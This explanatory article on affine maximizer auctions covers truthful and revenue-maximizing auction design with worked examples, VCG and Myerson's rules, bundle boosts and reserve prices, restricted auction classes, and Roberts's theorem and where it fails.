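# Affine maximizer auctions: learning truthful, revenue-maximizing auctions for several bidders

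## The problem: selling several items to several bidders for the most revenue

Auction theory studies rules for selling things when the seller does not know what each buyer would pay. Governments sell radio spectrum under such rules, and search engines sell advertising slots. For a single item, economists have known since 1981 which rules bring the seller the most money on average. Nobody has found a general answer for several items and several bidders, so much recent work uses computers to search for good auctions. One family to search is the affine maximizer auction (AMA), which picks the allocation of items with the highest weighted and adjusted sum of bids. Whatever weights and adjustments the seller sets, bidders have no reason to lie about what they would pay.

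### Bidders, values and honest bids

Several bidders compete for several items, and there is only one copy of each item. A bidder's *valuation* specifies how much money each bundle of items is worth to them. It is *additive* if a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values, and *unit-demand* if a bundle is worth only as much as its most valuable item, as for a traveller who needs one hotel room tonight. Bidders know their own valuations, but the seller knows only the *prior distribution*, which describes how likely each valuation is. In the standard test case, every bidder's value for every item is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, written U[0,1].

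Bidders bid by reporting their valuations, honestly or not. The auction uses the bids to choose an *allocation*, which is what each bidder gets, and a *payment* from each bidder. The seller may keep some items. An allocation can be a *lottery*, which gives items to bidders with probabilities between 0 and 1. A bidder's *utility* is the value of what they receive minus what they pay, averaged over the lottery if there is one. The seller wants to maximize expected revenue, which is the total payment averaged over the prior.

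An auction is *truthful* if bidding one's true values is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the others bid. Write u(v; b, b′) for the utility of a bidder with true valuation v who bids b while the others bid b′. The condition is then

u(v; v, b′) ≥ u(v; b, b′) for every v, b and b′.

Researchers also call such auctions strategy-proof or dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC). An auction is *individually rational* if bidding truthfully never leaves a bidder worse off than not taking part, so that u(v; v, b′) ≥ 0. *Optimal Auctions Through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) measures departures from truthfulness by *regret*, the most a bidder could gain by misreporting while the other bids stay fixed. For example, in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, a bidder with value 0.8 facing a rival bid of 0.3 gains nothing by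 bidding 0.8. Bidding just above 0.3 would gain them almost 0.5, so the regret is 0.5.

The revelation principle removes most of the worry that a seller who considers only truthful auctions might earn less than from an auction in which everyone shades their bids. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, explain the principle by imagining an "interface layer" between the bidders and the original auction. Bidders tell the interface their values, and it enters the bids that would have served them best. In the pay-your-own-bid auction with two U[0,1] bidders, for instance, each does best to bid half their value if the other does the same. An interface that receives a value of 0.8 and enters a bid of 0.4 produces the same sale at the same price, and the bidder now does best to report their true value.

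In that example, bidding honestly is best only if the rival is also honest and the prior is right. This property, called Bayesian incentive compatibility, is weaker than full truthfulness. The principle guarantees full truthfulness only when each bidder in the original auction had a strategy that was best whatever the others did. Requiring full truthfulness can therefore reduce revenue, but it means bidders need to know nothing about one another.

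### Second-price and VCG auctions

The simplest truthful auction is the second-price auction, which sells one item to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay if they win. Someone who values the item at 0.8 wants to win at any price below 0.8 and lose at any price above it, and bidding 0.8 ensures both.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction extends the idea to several items. It picks the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges each bidder the loss their presence causes the others. That loss is the highest total value the others could have had without this bidder, minus the total value they get in the chosen allocation.

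Suppose two additive bidders want items x and y. Bidder 1 values them at 0.9 and 0.2, and bidder 2 values them at 0.3 and 0.7. Total value is highest, at 1.6, when bidder 1 gets x and bidder 2 gets y. Without bidder 1, bidder 2 would get both items, worth 1.0, instead of just y, worth 0.7, so bidder 1 pays the difference of 0.3. Without bidder 2, bidder 1 would get a value of 1.1 instead of 0.9, so bidder 2 pays 0.2. With additive values, this gives the same result as a separate second-price auction for each item.

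Bidding honestly is optimal in a VCG auction because a bidder's utility is their own true value for the chosen allocation plus the others' reported values, minus an amount their bid cannot affect. If the bidder reports honestly, the auction chooses the allocation that maximizes this sum, so lying cannot increase their utility.

VCG gives items to the bidders who value them most, but it can raise little revenue. In the example, the seller collects 0.5 from a sale worth 1.6 to the buyers. A second-price auction for the pair of items would have raised 1.0, since bidder 1 values the pair at 1.1 and bidder 2 at 1.0.

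### Myerson's answer for one item

Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, found the revenue-maximizing way to sell a single item. The central notion is the *virtual value*. If F(v) is the probability that a bidder's value is at most v, and f(v) is the density at v, the virtual value is

φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v).

The formula can be explained by a seller setting a price v for one buyer. Lowering the price slightly brings in possible buyers with values just below v, each paying about v, but it also gives a discount to those with higher values, who would have bought anyway. The virtual value is the revenue gained per new buyer minus those discounts, so the seller should keep lowering the price only while it is positive.

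With several bidders, the item goes to the bidder with the highest virtual value, provided it is not negative, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. This rule works when virtual values rise with values, as they do for uniform, exponential and many other distributions. Myerson's theory includes a fix for the others. In lecture slides for a University of Toronto course, Nisarg Shah applies the formula to a single bidder whose value is uniform on [0,1]. Then F(v) = v and f(v) = 1, so φ(v) = 2v − 1, which is zero at v = 0.5. If all bidders share this prior, the optimal auction is a second-price auction with a reserve price of 0.5, so the seller keeps the item if every bid is below 0.5.

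Dütting and colleagues report that with two such bidders, the reserve raises expected revenue from 1/3 to 5/12. Half the time, exactly one bidder is above 0.5, and the reserve raises the price from an average of 0.25 to 0.5, which adds 1/8 to expected revenue. A quarter of the time, both are below 0.5 and the item goes unsold. The seller then loses an average price of 1/6, which reduces expected revenue by 1/24, so the net gain is 1/12.

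### Why several items are harder

Running Myerson's auction separately for each item is truthful but in general not optimal, even with one additive bidder whose values for the items are independent. Suppose there are two items, and the bidder's value for each is uniform on [0,1]. Selling each item at 0.5 earns 0.5 in expectation. Selling them only as a pair, at about 0.816, earns 0.544, because the sum of the two values varies less relative to its mean than either value does, so a well-chosen price loses fewer sales. The optimal auction offers each item at 2/3 and the pair at about 0.862, and earns 0.549. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) uses this figure as a benchmark.

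Lotteries can also raise revenue. Suppose a single bidder values item x at 1 or 2 and item y at 1 or 3, with all four combinations equally likely. No list of fixed prices for x, y and the pair earns more than 2.5 on average. Suppose the seller instead offers both items for 4, or x plus a 50% chance of y for 2.5, with ties broken in the seller's favor. A bidder with values 2 and 1 buys the lottery, a bidder who values y at 3 buys the pair, and a bidder with values 1 and 1 buys nothing. Average revenue is 2.625. The lottery lets the seller charge the bidder with values 2 and 1 something for y while keeping the price of the pair at 4. Selling that bidder both items outright would require lowering the pair's price to 3 for everyone.

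Even with one bidder, the best auction may need infinitely many lotteries, and the best achievable revenue can fall when the bidder's values rise. Giannakopoulos and Hahn (2026) list both among the known obstacles in *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions*. They prove that, for one additive bidder with independent item values, the optimal revenue is at most 2.5 times what the seller gets from the better of two simple methods, selling every item separately or selling everything as one bundle. They also construct a case where the ratio is 2.19, so the simple methods can lose more than half of the optimal revenue.

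### What theory has solved exactly

Most exact solutions concern one bidder and particular priors. Yao's *On Solutions for the Maximum Revenue Multi-item Auction* (2016, often cited by its 2017 conference version) gave the first for several bidders and several items. It covers two items and any number of additive bidders whose values are independent and identically distributed over two levels. With two bidders and levels 1 and 2 equally likely, selling the items separately earns 3, selling them as a pair earns 2.8125, and the optimal fully truthful auction earns 3.125. That auction sells each item at 2, except that when one bidder bids 1 on both items, it offers the other bidder the pair for 3. The best Bayesian incentive compatible auction earns 3.1875, which is 2% more than the best fully truthful one.

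*Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (Liu, Liu and Wang, October 2026) extended the two-level case to any number of items. An item on which someone bids high goes to one of the high bidders. The items on which everyone bids low go together to the bidder who was the sole high bidder on the most items, or stay unsold if the corresponding virtual value is not positive. No lottery is necessary. When the number of possible values can grow beyond two, computing the optimal revenue is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting the solutions of difficult combinatorial puzzles), even with one bidder or with only two items.

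In November 2026, Okada and Mikami partly solved the next case, two bidders and two items with uniformly distributed values. *Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items* (Okada and Mikami, 2026) covers values uniform on [c, c+1] when c is at least 91/15, or about 6.07. The optimal auction is an affine maximizer and uses no lotteries. It splits the items only if each bidder values a different item by over 1/3 more than the other bidder does. Otherwise, the bidder with the higher total value gets both items, unless neither total exceeds a reserve slightly above 2c, in which case the seller keeps both. Okada and Mikami checked the theorem in the proof assistant Lean.

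For U[0,1], Okada and Mikami solve only the restricted problem in which the seller must sell both items. The same rule without the reserve is optimal for this problem and earns 637/810, about 0.786. In the earlier example, it would still split the items, but bidder 1 would pay 0.63 and bidder 2 would pay 0.53, instead of the 0.3 and 0.2 they would pay under VCG. A seller who may keep items can earn more on average, since two separate Myerson auctions earn 0.833.

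The most revenue a truthful auction can earn here is still unknown, but the range of possible values is narrow. *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) uses a neural network to learn a truthful auction that earns about 0.876. Jiang and colleagues proved that no truthful, individually rational auction can earn more than 0.892. Their method attaches a multiplier to each truthfulness condition. Any multipliers that satisfy a balance condition give a valid upper bound on revenue, so a neural network can search for a low bound without having to find the lowest one.

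### Computing auctions instead of deriving them

Conitzer and Sandholm's 2002 paper began automated mechanism design, in which a computer constructs the rules for each setting from the participants, their possible preferences, the prior and the designer's objective. The paper analyzed collective decisions without payments, such as votes. Finding the best deterministic rules for these decisions is NP-complete even with two participants, but allowing lotteries turns the task into a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently relative to the size of its input. For auctions, that input quickly becomes too large. With k possible values per item, n bidders and m items, there are k^(nm) combinations of values, and the program needs variables and truthfulness conditions for each. Jiang and colleagues could solve the case of two bidders and two items with ten values per item, but found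 it intractable from twelve. A grid of ten values is too coarse to approximate continuous values well. With values rounded up to the grid, the exact optimum is 1.02, well above the 0.892 upper bound for U[0,1].

Differentiable economics avoids listing the combinations. The designer writes the auction as a function with adjustable parameters, samples valuations from the prior, and changes the parameters by gradient descent, in small steps that raise the average revenue on the samples. RochetNet, by Dütting and colleagues, is exactly truthful but handles only one bidder. Their RegretNet handles several bidders but only penalizes regret, and even small regrets can matter. On the two-bidder U[0,1] problem, Jiang and colleagues report revenue of 0.908 for RegretNet, which is more than any truthful auction can earn. Affine maximizer auctions are exactly truthful with several bidders but, as Wang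 and colleagues stress, they leave some truthful auctions out of the search.

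## How an affine maximizer auction chooses and charges

An affine maximizer auction (AMA) chooses and charges in the same way as VCG, but it scores allocations differently. VCG scores an allocation by adding up the bidders' reported values for it. An AMA multiplies each bidder's value by a number set for that bidder before adding them up, then adds a number set for that allocation. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2016), in *Sample Complexity of Automated Mechanism Design*, trace the class to a 1979 paper by Kevin Roberts.

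### The allocation rule

Before any bids arrive, the seller draws up an *allocation list* of candidate allocations. The seller also gives each bidder i a positive *weight* wᵢ and each allocation A a *boost* λ(A), which can be positive, negative or zero. Let bᵢ(A) be the value that bidder i's bid puts on their own part of A. The *affine welfare* of A is

W(A) = w₁b₁(A) + w₂b₂(A) + … + wₙbₙ(A) + λ(A).

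The auction picks the allocation A* with the highest affine welfare and breaks ties by a fixed order. The term "affine" comes from mathematics, where an affine function is a weighted sum plus a constant.

The traditional list contains every way of handing out whole items. Each item can go to any of the n bidders or stay with the seller, so m items give (n+1)^m allocations, which is 9 for two bidders and two items but over a million for three bidders and ten items. *A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design* (Duan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses a more general definition, in which the seller may list any allocations, including lotteries. If a lottery gives bidder i each item j with probability aᵢⱼ, an additive bidder values it at the sum over items of aᵢⱼ times their value for item j. For each item, the probabilities across bidders must sum to at most 1.

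Leaving an allocation off the list has the same effect as giving it a very large negative boost. For example, if the list contains only the allocations that give all the items to a single bidder, and all bidders have the same weight and all allocations the same boost, the AMA is a second-price auction for the whole bundle.

Adding the same number to every boost changes neither the winning allocation nor, as the next formula shows, the payments, so only the differences between boosts matter. *Mode Connectivity in Auction Design* (2023) can therefore set the boost of a default option, in which nobody gets anything, to 0 without loss of generality. Multiplying all weights and boosts by the same positive number also leaves the allocation and payments unchanged.

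### The payment rule

Let Oᵢ(A) be the affine welfare of A without bidder i's term. It is the sum of wⱼbⱼ(A) over all the other bidders j, plus λ(A). Bidder i pays

pᵢ = (1/wᵢ) [max Oᵢ − Oᵢ(A*)],

where max Oᵢ is the highest value of Oᵢ for any allocation on the list. This is the best score the auction could have reached if it had ignored bidder i's bid. The second term is what remains of the winning score when bidder i's own contribution is taken away. The difference is the loss that bidder i causes, and dividing by wᵢ converts it from weighted units into money. If bidder i's bid does not change the outcome, the two terms are equal and bidder i pays nothing. With all weights equal to 1 and all boosts equal to 0, the formula gives the VCG payment.

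Likhodedov and Sandholm (2004), in *Methods for Boosting Revenue in Combinatorial Auctions*, define the first term differently, using the best allocation in which bidder i gets nothing. Their auction is also truthful, but the seller may have to pay a bidder. With one bidder, one item and a boost of 0.2 on selling it, the seller pays the bidder 0.2 to take the item under their formula, while the bidder pays nothing under the one above.

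### Why honest bidding is best

An AMA is truthful because it meets two conditions. A bidder's own bid does not affect the price of any given outcome, and the auction picks the outcome that is best for the bidder at those prices. Nisan explains in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* that an auction is truthful exactly when it meets both conditions.

Fix the other bids, and let vᵢ be bidder i's true valuation. Define the price of allocation A to bidder i as

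Pᵢ(A) = (1/wᵢ) [max Oᵢ − Oᵢ(A)].

If the auction picks A, this is what bidder i pays. Neither term contains bidder i's bid, so the bid can change which allocation wins but not what any allocation costs. At these prices, allocation A gives bidder i a utility of

vᵢ(A) − Pᵢ(A) = (1/wᵢ) [wᵢvᵢ(A) + Oᵢ(A) − max Oᵢ].

If bidder i bids honestly, the first two terms in the brackets add up to W(A), the affine welfare of A. The third term is the same for every allocation and wᵢ is positive, so the allocation with the highest affine welfare is also the one bidder i would choose from the list at these prices. The auction picks that allocation when bidder i bids honestly, so no other bid can get bidder i a better outcome.

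The same argument applies to every bidder. Because the auction chooses one allocation for all of them, it never assigns an item to two people. The argument also covers lotteries if bidders care only about their average utility, but a bidder who dislikes risk might still gain by misreporting.

The formula needs a single weight for each bidder. Likhodedov and Sandholm state that no auction that counts a bidder's values double for some bundles but not for others is truthful for all possible valuations, though this might seem useful when a bidder is strong on one bundle and weak on another. In the utility formula, dividing by wᵢ recovers the bidder's true values only because wᵢ multiplied all of them. Adding an amount for a particular bundle doesn't cause this problem, because it only changes the bundle's price.

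With one bidder, an AMA reduces to a price list. There are no other bids, so Oᵢ(A) is λ(A). If the weight is 1 and selling nothing has the highest boost, 0, the price of A is −λ(A). The earlier offer of two items for 4, or a lottery for 2.5, is an AMA with boosts of −4 and −2.5. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson, 2022) uses this correspondence to present AMAs as extending RochetNet, the one-bidder network, to several bidders.

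### Why taking part never costs a bidder anything

To prove individual rationality, let B be an allocation that maximizes Oᵢ. If bidder i bids honestly, then W(B) = wᵢvᵢ(B) + max Oᵢ, which is at least max Oᵢ because bidders never put a negative value on what they get. The auction picks A* to maximize W, so W(A*) ≥ W(B) ≥ max Oᵢ. Bidder i's utility, (1/wᵢ) [W(A*) − max Oᵢ], therefore cannot be negative.

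Payments cannot be negative either, because Oᵢ(A*) cannot exceed max Oᵢ. Curry and colleagues also require the list to include the option of selling nothing and charging nothing, but the proof holds without it.

Replacing max Oᵢ with any other function of the other bidders' bids would keep the auction truthful, as Nisan shows, since bidder i cannot influence that function. *Mixed Bundling Auctions* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Moldovanu, 2006) proves for equal weights that the seller cannot use this freedom to charge more if values can be as low as zero. Any truthful payment rule that charged more for the same allocations would leave some bidder worse off than staying away. If the lowest possible values are above zero, the seller can charge more, and the paper's formula does so by replacing the absent bidder with an imagined one who has the lowest possible values.

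### How a bundle boost raises revenue

In the earlier example, bidder 1 values items x and y at 0.9 and 0.2, and bidder 2 values them at 0.3 and 0.7. VCG gives x to bidder 1 for 0.3 and y to bidder 2 for 0.2. If the seller keeps both weights at 1 but adds a boost of 0.4 to each of the two allocations that give both items to one bidder, the split still has the highest affine welfare, at 1.6. Giving both items to bidder 1 scores 1.1 + 0.4 = 1.5, and giving both to bidder 2 scores 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4.

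The allocation is unchanged, but the payments are higher. Without bidder 1, the auction would give bidder 2 both items, for a score of 1.4. In the split, bidder 2 contributes 0.7, so bidder 1 pays the difference of 0.7. Without bidder 2, bidder 1 would get both items, for a score of 1.5. Bidder 1 contributes 0.9 in the split, so bidder 2 pays 0.6. Revenue rises from 0.5 to 1.3.

With a boost of 0.6, giving both items to bidder 1 scores 1.7, which is higher than the split's score. Bidder 1 then pays 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, and bidder 2 pays nothing. The table lists the prices bidder 1 faces and the results in each case.

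| Bundle boost | Price of x | Price of y | Price of both | Bidder 1 gets | Bidder 1 pays | Bidder 2 pays | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | x | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 | x | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 | both | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The price of the pair stays at 1.0, the most bidder 2 would have paid for it. The boost acts as a surcharge on buying only one item. At 0.4, bidder 1 still prefers x alone to the pair, because x alone gives a utility of 0.2 and the pair gives 0.1. At 0.6, x alone would give a utility of 0, so bidder 1 prefers the pair.

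Jehiel and colleagues picture a λ-auction, which is an AMA with equal weights, as VCG with an imaginary extra bidder. This bidder cannot receive any items but values each allocation at its boost. In the example, the imaginary bidder would gain 0.4 if one person got both items. Bidders 1 and 2 each prevent that by being present, so each must pay for the whole loss and the seller collects it twice.

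For these bids, revenue is 0.5 plus twice the boost until the boost reaches 0.5, where revenue drops from 1.5 to 1.0. Jehiel and colleagues prove that such a drop always equals the value lost when the allocation changes. Here the items are worth 1.6 to the bidders who get them before the drop and 1.1 after it. The bidders' combined utility is 0.1 on both sides of the drop, so the seller's revenue falls by the full 0.5.

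The seller has to choose the boost without knowing where the drop will be. Jehiel and colleagues find the best boost for two bidders with U[0,1] values. With a boost of c between 0 and 1, the auction splits the items with probability ½(1 − c)⁴. Raising c by a small ε brings in an extra 2ε from each split, for an average gain of (1 − c)⁴ε. But with probability 2(1 − c)³ε, it also turns a split into a sale of the pair, which reduces revenue by c. The gain and loss balance when 1 − c = 2c, so the best boost is 1/3.

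Expected revenue rises from 2/3 with no boost to about 0.786 at a boost of 1/3. It then falls to 0.767 at a boost of 1, where one bidder always gets both items. Okada and Mikami later proved that the auction with a boost of 1/3 is optimal for a seller who must sell both items.

The gain extends to other priors. Jehiel and colleagues prove that, for any number of bidders and items, some intermediate boost yields more revenue than both VCG and selling everything as one bundle. They assume the bidders are alike and values are independent across items.

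Without such assumptions, a bundle boost can reduce revenue. The boost raises a bidder's payment if the auction would have chosen the boosted allocation without that bidder, and lowers it if the boosted allocation wins. With three bidders, one may win both items when, without that bidder, the other two would have split them. The boost then gives the winner a discount. This matters most if the same bidder often has the highest value for every item. Jehiel and colleagues construct a correlated prior of this kind, where even a small bundle boost lowers expected revenue.

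### Why the seller must set the parameters before seeing the bids

The boost must be set before the bids arrive, because otherwise a bidder could lower their own price by lying. With the bids in the example, a boost just under 0.5 would earn the seller almost 1.5. Suppose the auction instead calculated the boost from the bids, always using the largest one that still leaves the items split. If both bidders are honest, the boost is 0.5, and bidder 1 pays 0.8 for x. But if bidder 1 bids only 0.31 for x, the split is worth 1.01, while the pair is worth 1.0 to bidder 2. The boost then shrinks to 0.01, and bidder 1 gets x for 0.31, which raises their utility from 0.1 to 0.59.

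The proof of truthfulness fails here because bidder 1's bid now affects Oᵢ through the boost, and so changes bidder 1's prices. The same would happen if the allocation list or the weights depended on the bids. In an AMA, therefore, the boosts, weights and allocation list cannot depend on the bids, however the seller finds good ones.

The seller can still use any information other than the bids, such as the prior or the results of past auctions. In Duan and colleagues' system, a neural network produces the allocation list, the weights and the boosts from public descriptions of the bidders and items. The resulting auction is exactly truthful because the network never receives the bids.

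### Reserve prices and weights

A boost on leaving an item unsold acts as a reserve price. With one item, weights of 1 and a boost of 0.5 on selling nothing, the AMA is a second-price auction with a reserve price of 0.5. For several items with separate reserve prices, Jehiel and colleagues give each allocation a boost equal to the sum of the reserve prices of its unsold items. In the two-item example, with a reserve price of 0.5 on each item, each bidder pays 0.5 and revenue is 1.0.

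The seller can instead boost only the allocation in which nothing is sold. This sets a minimum for the bidders' total value, but the seller may be paid less than that minimum. With a boost of 1.2 in the example, the sale goes ahead because the split is worth 1.6. Bidder 1 pays 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 and bidder 2 pays 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, for a total of 0.8. In an auction with two bidders and five items, Duan and colleagues found that their trained network gave a substantial boost to the empty allocation, which won when all the bids were low.

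Weights change how much each bidder's values count against the others'. If the seller uses no boosts in the two-item example but doubles bidder 2's weight, bidder 1 still wins x and bidder 2 still wins y. Bidder 1 now has to beat twice bidder 2's value for x, and so pays 0.6 instead of 0.3. Bidder 2 pays 0.1 for y instead of 0.2. Revenue rises from 0.5 to 0.7. But if bidder 2's weight exceeds 3, bidder 2 wins both items and pays less than 0.37 in total, so weights, like boosts, can be set too high.

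Favoring weak bidders in this way can make strong ones pay more. Likhodedov and Sandholm describe a one-item auction in which one bidder's value is uniform on [2,3] and the others' values are uniform on [0,1]. With just one rival, the strong bidder always wins a second-price auction and pays 0.5 on average, despite always being willing to pay at least 2. Halving the strong bidder's weight doubles the average payment to 1, and the strong bidder still always wins. A reserve price of 2 works even better in this example, because the strong bidder always pays it.

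Sometimes the optimal auction needs both weights and boosts. Suppose bidder 1's value for a single item is uniform on [0,1], and bidder 2's is exponential with mean 1. Their virtual values are 2v − 1 and v − 1, so Myerson's auction picks the largest of 2b₁ − 1, b₂ − 1 and 0, where 0 stands for keeping the item. An AMA with weights of 2 and 1 and a boost of 1 on keeping the item picks the largest of 2b₁, b₂ and 1. This is the same comparison with 1 added to each number, so the two auctions are identical. Each bidder's reserve price is the boost divided by their weight, which gives 1/2 for bidder 1 and 1 for bidder 2.

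### Restricted versions

Researchers often study AMAs with fewer free parameters, which are easier to analyze or tune. The table gives the main classes, assuming n bidders, m items and the full list of deterministic allocations. The definitions mostly follow Balcan and colleagues, who arrange the classes in a hierarchy.

| Class | Weights | Boost of allocation A | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
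| VCG | all 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed bundling auction | all 1 | c if one bidder gets every item, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Mixed bundling auction with reserve prices | all 1 | the same, plus the reserve prices of the unsold items | m + 1 |
| λ-auction | all 1 | any number | (n+1)^m |
| Virtual valuations combinatorial auction (VVCA) | any positive numbers | c₁(A₁) + … + cₙ(Aₙ), where Aᵢ is bidder i's bundle | n + n·2^m |
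| AMA | any positive numbers | any number | n + (n+1)^m |

The two-item example with a boost of 0.4 is a *mixed bundling auction*, named after the way shops sell goods both separately and as a discounted bundle. Adding reserve prices makes the auction more like such a shop. Tang and Sandholm (2012), in *Mixed-bundling auctions with reserve prices*, work out the prices that one of two bidders faces for every possible rival bid. Suppose the reserve price of each item is 0.6 and the bundle boost is 0.3. If the rival bids close to zero, the bidder can buy either item for 0.6 or both for 0.9. These prices are close to the 2/3 and 0.862 that are optimal for a single bidder with U[0,1] values. If the rival bids more than 0.6 on each item, the bidder can buy both for the rival's total bid, or either item for the rival's bid on that item plus 0.3.

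Jehiel and colleagues calculate that with two U[0,1] bidders, these parameters yield revenue of 0.870, compared with 0.833 for separate auctions with optimal reserve prices. They also prove that, under the same assumptions as before, adding a small bundle boost to separate auctions with optimal reserve prices always raises revenue.

A *λ-auction* can boost any allocation but must give all bidders' values the same weight. A *virtual valuations combinatorial auction* (VVCA) allows unequal weights, but its boost for each allocation must be a sum of one term per bidder, each depending only on that bidder's own bundle. *Automated Design of Revenue-Maximizing Combinatorial Auctions* (Sandholm and Likhodedov, 2015) describes a VVCA as VCG run on transformed valuations. Bidder i's value for a bundle S becomes wᵢvᵢ(S) + cᵢ(S), by analogy with Myerson's virtual values. This makes it easy to set a different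 reserve price for each bidder and bundle. For example, if a bidder has weight 1 and a term of 0 for getting nothing, setting cᵢ(S) to −2 ensures that they never get S for less than 2.

Mixed bundling auctions, with or without reserve prices, belong to both classes. To write one as a VVCA, the seller sets cᵢ(S) to minus the sum of the reserve prices of the items in S, and adds c if S contains every item. These boosts differ from those in the table only by a constant, so the auction is the same.

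A boost on selling nothing does not split in this way. Suppose there are two bidders, and selling nothing has a boost of 1.2 while every other allocation has a boost of 0. In a VVCA, the boost for giving x to bidder 1 and y to bidder 2, plus the boost for selling nothing, must equal the boost for selling only x to bidder 1 plus the boost for selling only y to bidder 2, because both sums contain the same four per-bidder terms. Here the first sum is 1.2 and the second is 0, so no VVCA has these boosts.

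This restriction means a VVCA needs far fewer parameters. With three bidders and ten items, an AMA with the full list has 1,048,576 boosts, while a VVCA has 3,072 bidder-and-bundle terms. *Automated Deterministic Auction Design with Objective Decomposition* (Duan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses VVCAs for this reason. *Generalization Guarantees for Multi-item Profit Maximization* (2017) describes another way to reduce the number, by choosing a small set of allocations in advance and boosting only those.

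## Which truthful auctions are affine maximizers

Roberts (1979) proved that, under certain conditions, every truthful rule is an affine maximizer. Auctions do not meet those conditions, so a seller who searches only among AMAs might miss a better truthful auction. Later work has only partly established which other truthful auctions exist.

### Roberts's theorem

The theorem concerns any group that must choose one outcome from a finite list. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (Mishra and Sen, 2018) gives the example of a city that can build an opera house, a school or a park. Each resident reports a value for every outcome, and a rule uses the reports to choose an outcome and set each resident's payment.

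Roberts assumed that the list has at least three outcomes and that each of them wins for some reports. He also assumed that a resident's values can be any numbers, positive or negative, in any combination, and that the rule is deterministic, so it never picks a lottery. Under these assumptions, for every truthful rule there are weights and boosts such that the rule always picks an outcome with the highest affine welfare.

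No weight is negative, and at least one is positive. Unlike an AMA, the theorem allows zero weights, because a rule that ignores some residents can still be truthful.

The theorem fails when there are only two outcomes. Suppose a city either builds a park or does nothing, and let dᵢ be how much more resident i values the park than doing nothing. The rule "build if d₁ + d₂³ > 0" is truthful with suitable payments. The city builds the park when d₁ exceeds −d₂³, a threshold that resident 1's report cannot affect, and the same reasoning applies to resident 2. But the rule is not an affine maximizer, because the boundary between building and not building is a curve, and weights and boosts can only produce a straight line.

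Mishra and Sen's proof shows how a third outcome rules out such curves. It starts from a property of every truthful rule. If the rule picks A, and every resident's value for A then rises by more than their value for any other outcome, the rule must still pick A. The reports can be changed one resident at a time. No single change can move the choice from A to another outcome B, because that resident would be switching to B at unchanged prices even though A had become more attractive relative to B.

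Next, suppose the rule is *neutral*, meaning that its choice depends only on the residents' values, not on which outcome is which. Each outcome is then a list of values, one per resident, and the rule ranks these lists. With three outcomes, we can compare three lists at once, which shows that the ranking has no cycles. Raising everyone's value moves a list up the ranking, and adding the same amounts to two lists does not change which ranks higher.

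With two residents, each list is a point in the plane. If points x and y tie, their midpoint ties with them too. If x beat the midpoint, shifting both points by half the distance from x to y would show that the midpoint beat y, so x would also beat y. Repeating this argument shows that tied points form straight lines, and shifting those lines shows that they are parallel. Their slope gives the ratio of the two weights.

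A rule that favors some outcomes needs one more step. Mishra and Sen give each outcome a handicap, the amount by which everyone's value for it must rise from zero before it ties with the winning outcome. Adding these handicaps to the residents' values turns the rule into a neutral one, and reversing that shift gives the boosts. This step relies on unrestricted values, because the shifted values must also be possible.

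### Why auctions escape the theorem

In an auction, an outcome is a complete allocation, and a bidder's values for allocations are restricted. Bidders normally care only about what they get themselves, so bidder 1 is indifferent to whether the remaining items go to bidder 2 or stay with the seller. Getting nothing is worth zero, adding items never lowers a bundle's value, and values usually have an upper limit. Each restriction removes some possible valuations and the truthfulness conditions that involve them, so more rules can be truthful.

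Leucci, Mamageishvili and Penna (2017), in *No truthful mechanism can be better than n approximate*, identify the first restriction, known as "no externalities", as the main reason Roberts's theorem does not apply to many practical problems. Mishra and Sen explain that this restriction blocks their proof because the proof must be able to raise any value slightly, but bidder 2's value for an allocation that gives everything to bidder 1 is always zero.

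When bidders are additive, a truthful auction need not be an AMA. Suppose two bidders compete for items x and y. The seller runs a second-price auction for x. For y, the seller counts bidder 2's bid double, so bidder 1 wins y by bidding more than twice bidder 2's bid and pays that amount. If bidder 2 wins y, they pay half of bidder 1's bid. Each sale is truthful, and an additive bidder's utility is the sum of their gains from the two sales, so the whole auction is truthful. An AMA gives each bidder a single weight, so it cannot match both the sale of x, which requires equal weights, and the sale of y, which requires bidder 2's weight to be double bidder 1's. Likhodedov and Sandholm's finding that all of a bidder's values must carry the same weight does not apply here, because it assumes that valuations can take any form.

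### A counterexample with bounded values

The theorem can fail when values have an upper limit, even if agents can value every outcome independently. Mishra and Sen give an example, which they credit to Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn and Benny Moldovanu. Two agents choose among outcomes a, b and c, and each agent's value for each outcome can be any number between 0 and 1.

The rule picks the outcome with the highest total value, after subtracting 1.5 from the total for a, unless agent 1 values c at least 0.5 more than b and agent 2 values b at least 0.5 more than c. In that case, it picks c. The table shows a case where this exception changes the choice.

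| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's value | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Agent 2's value | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Score without the exception | −1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Agent 1 prefers c to b by 0.6, and agent 2 prefers b to c by 0.8. The rule picks c, but b would win without the exception.

The rule is still truthful. When agent 2 prefers b to c by d, agent 1 must pay d more for c than for b, up to a maximum of 0.5. Here agent 1 pays an extra 0.5 for c, which it values 0.6 more than b. Agent 2 gains nothing by lying, because the rule picks c whatever agent 2 reports once agent 1 prefers c to b by at least 0.5.

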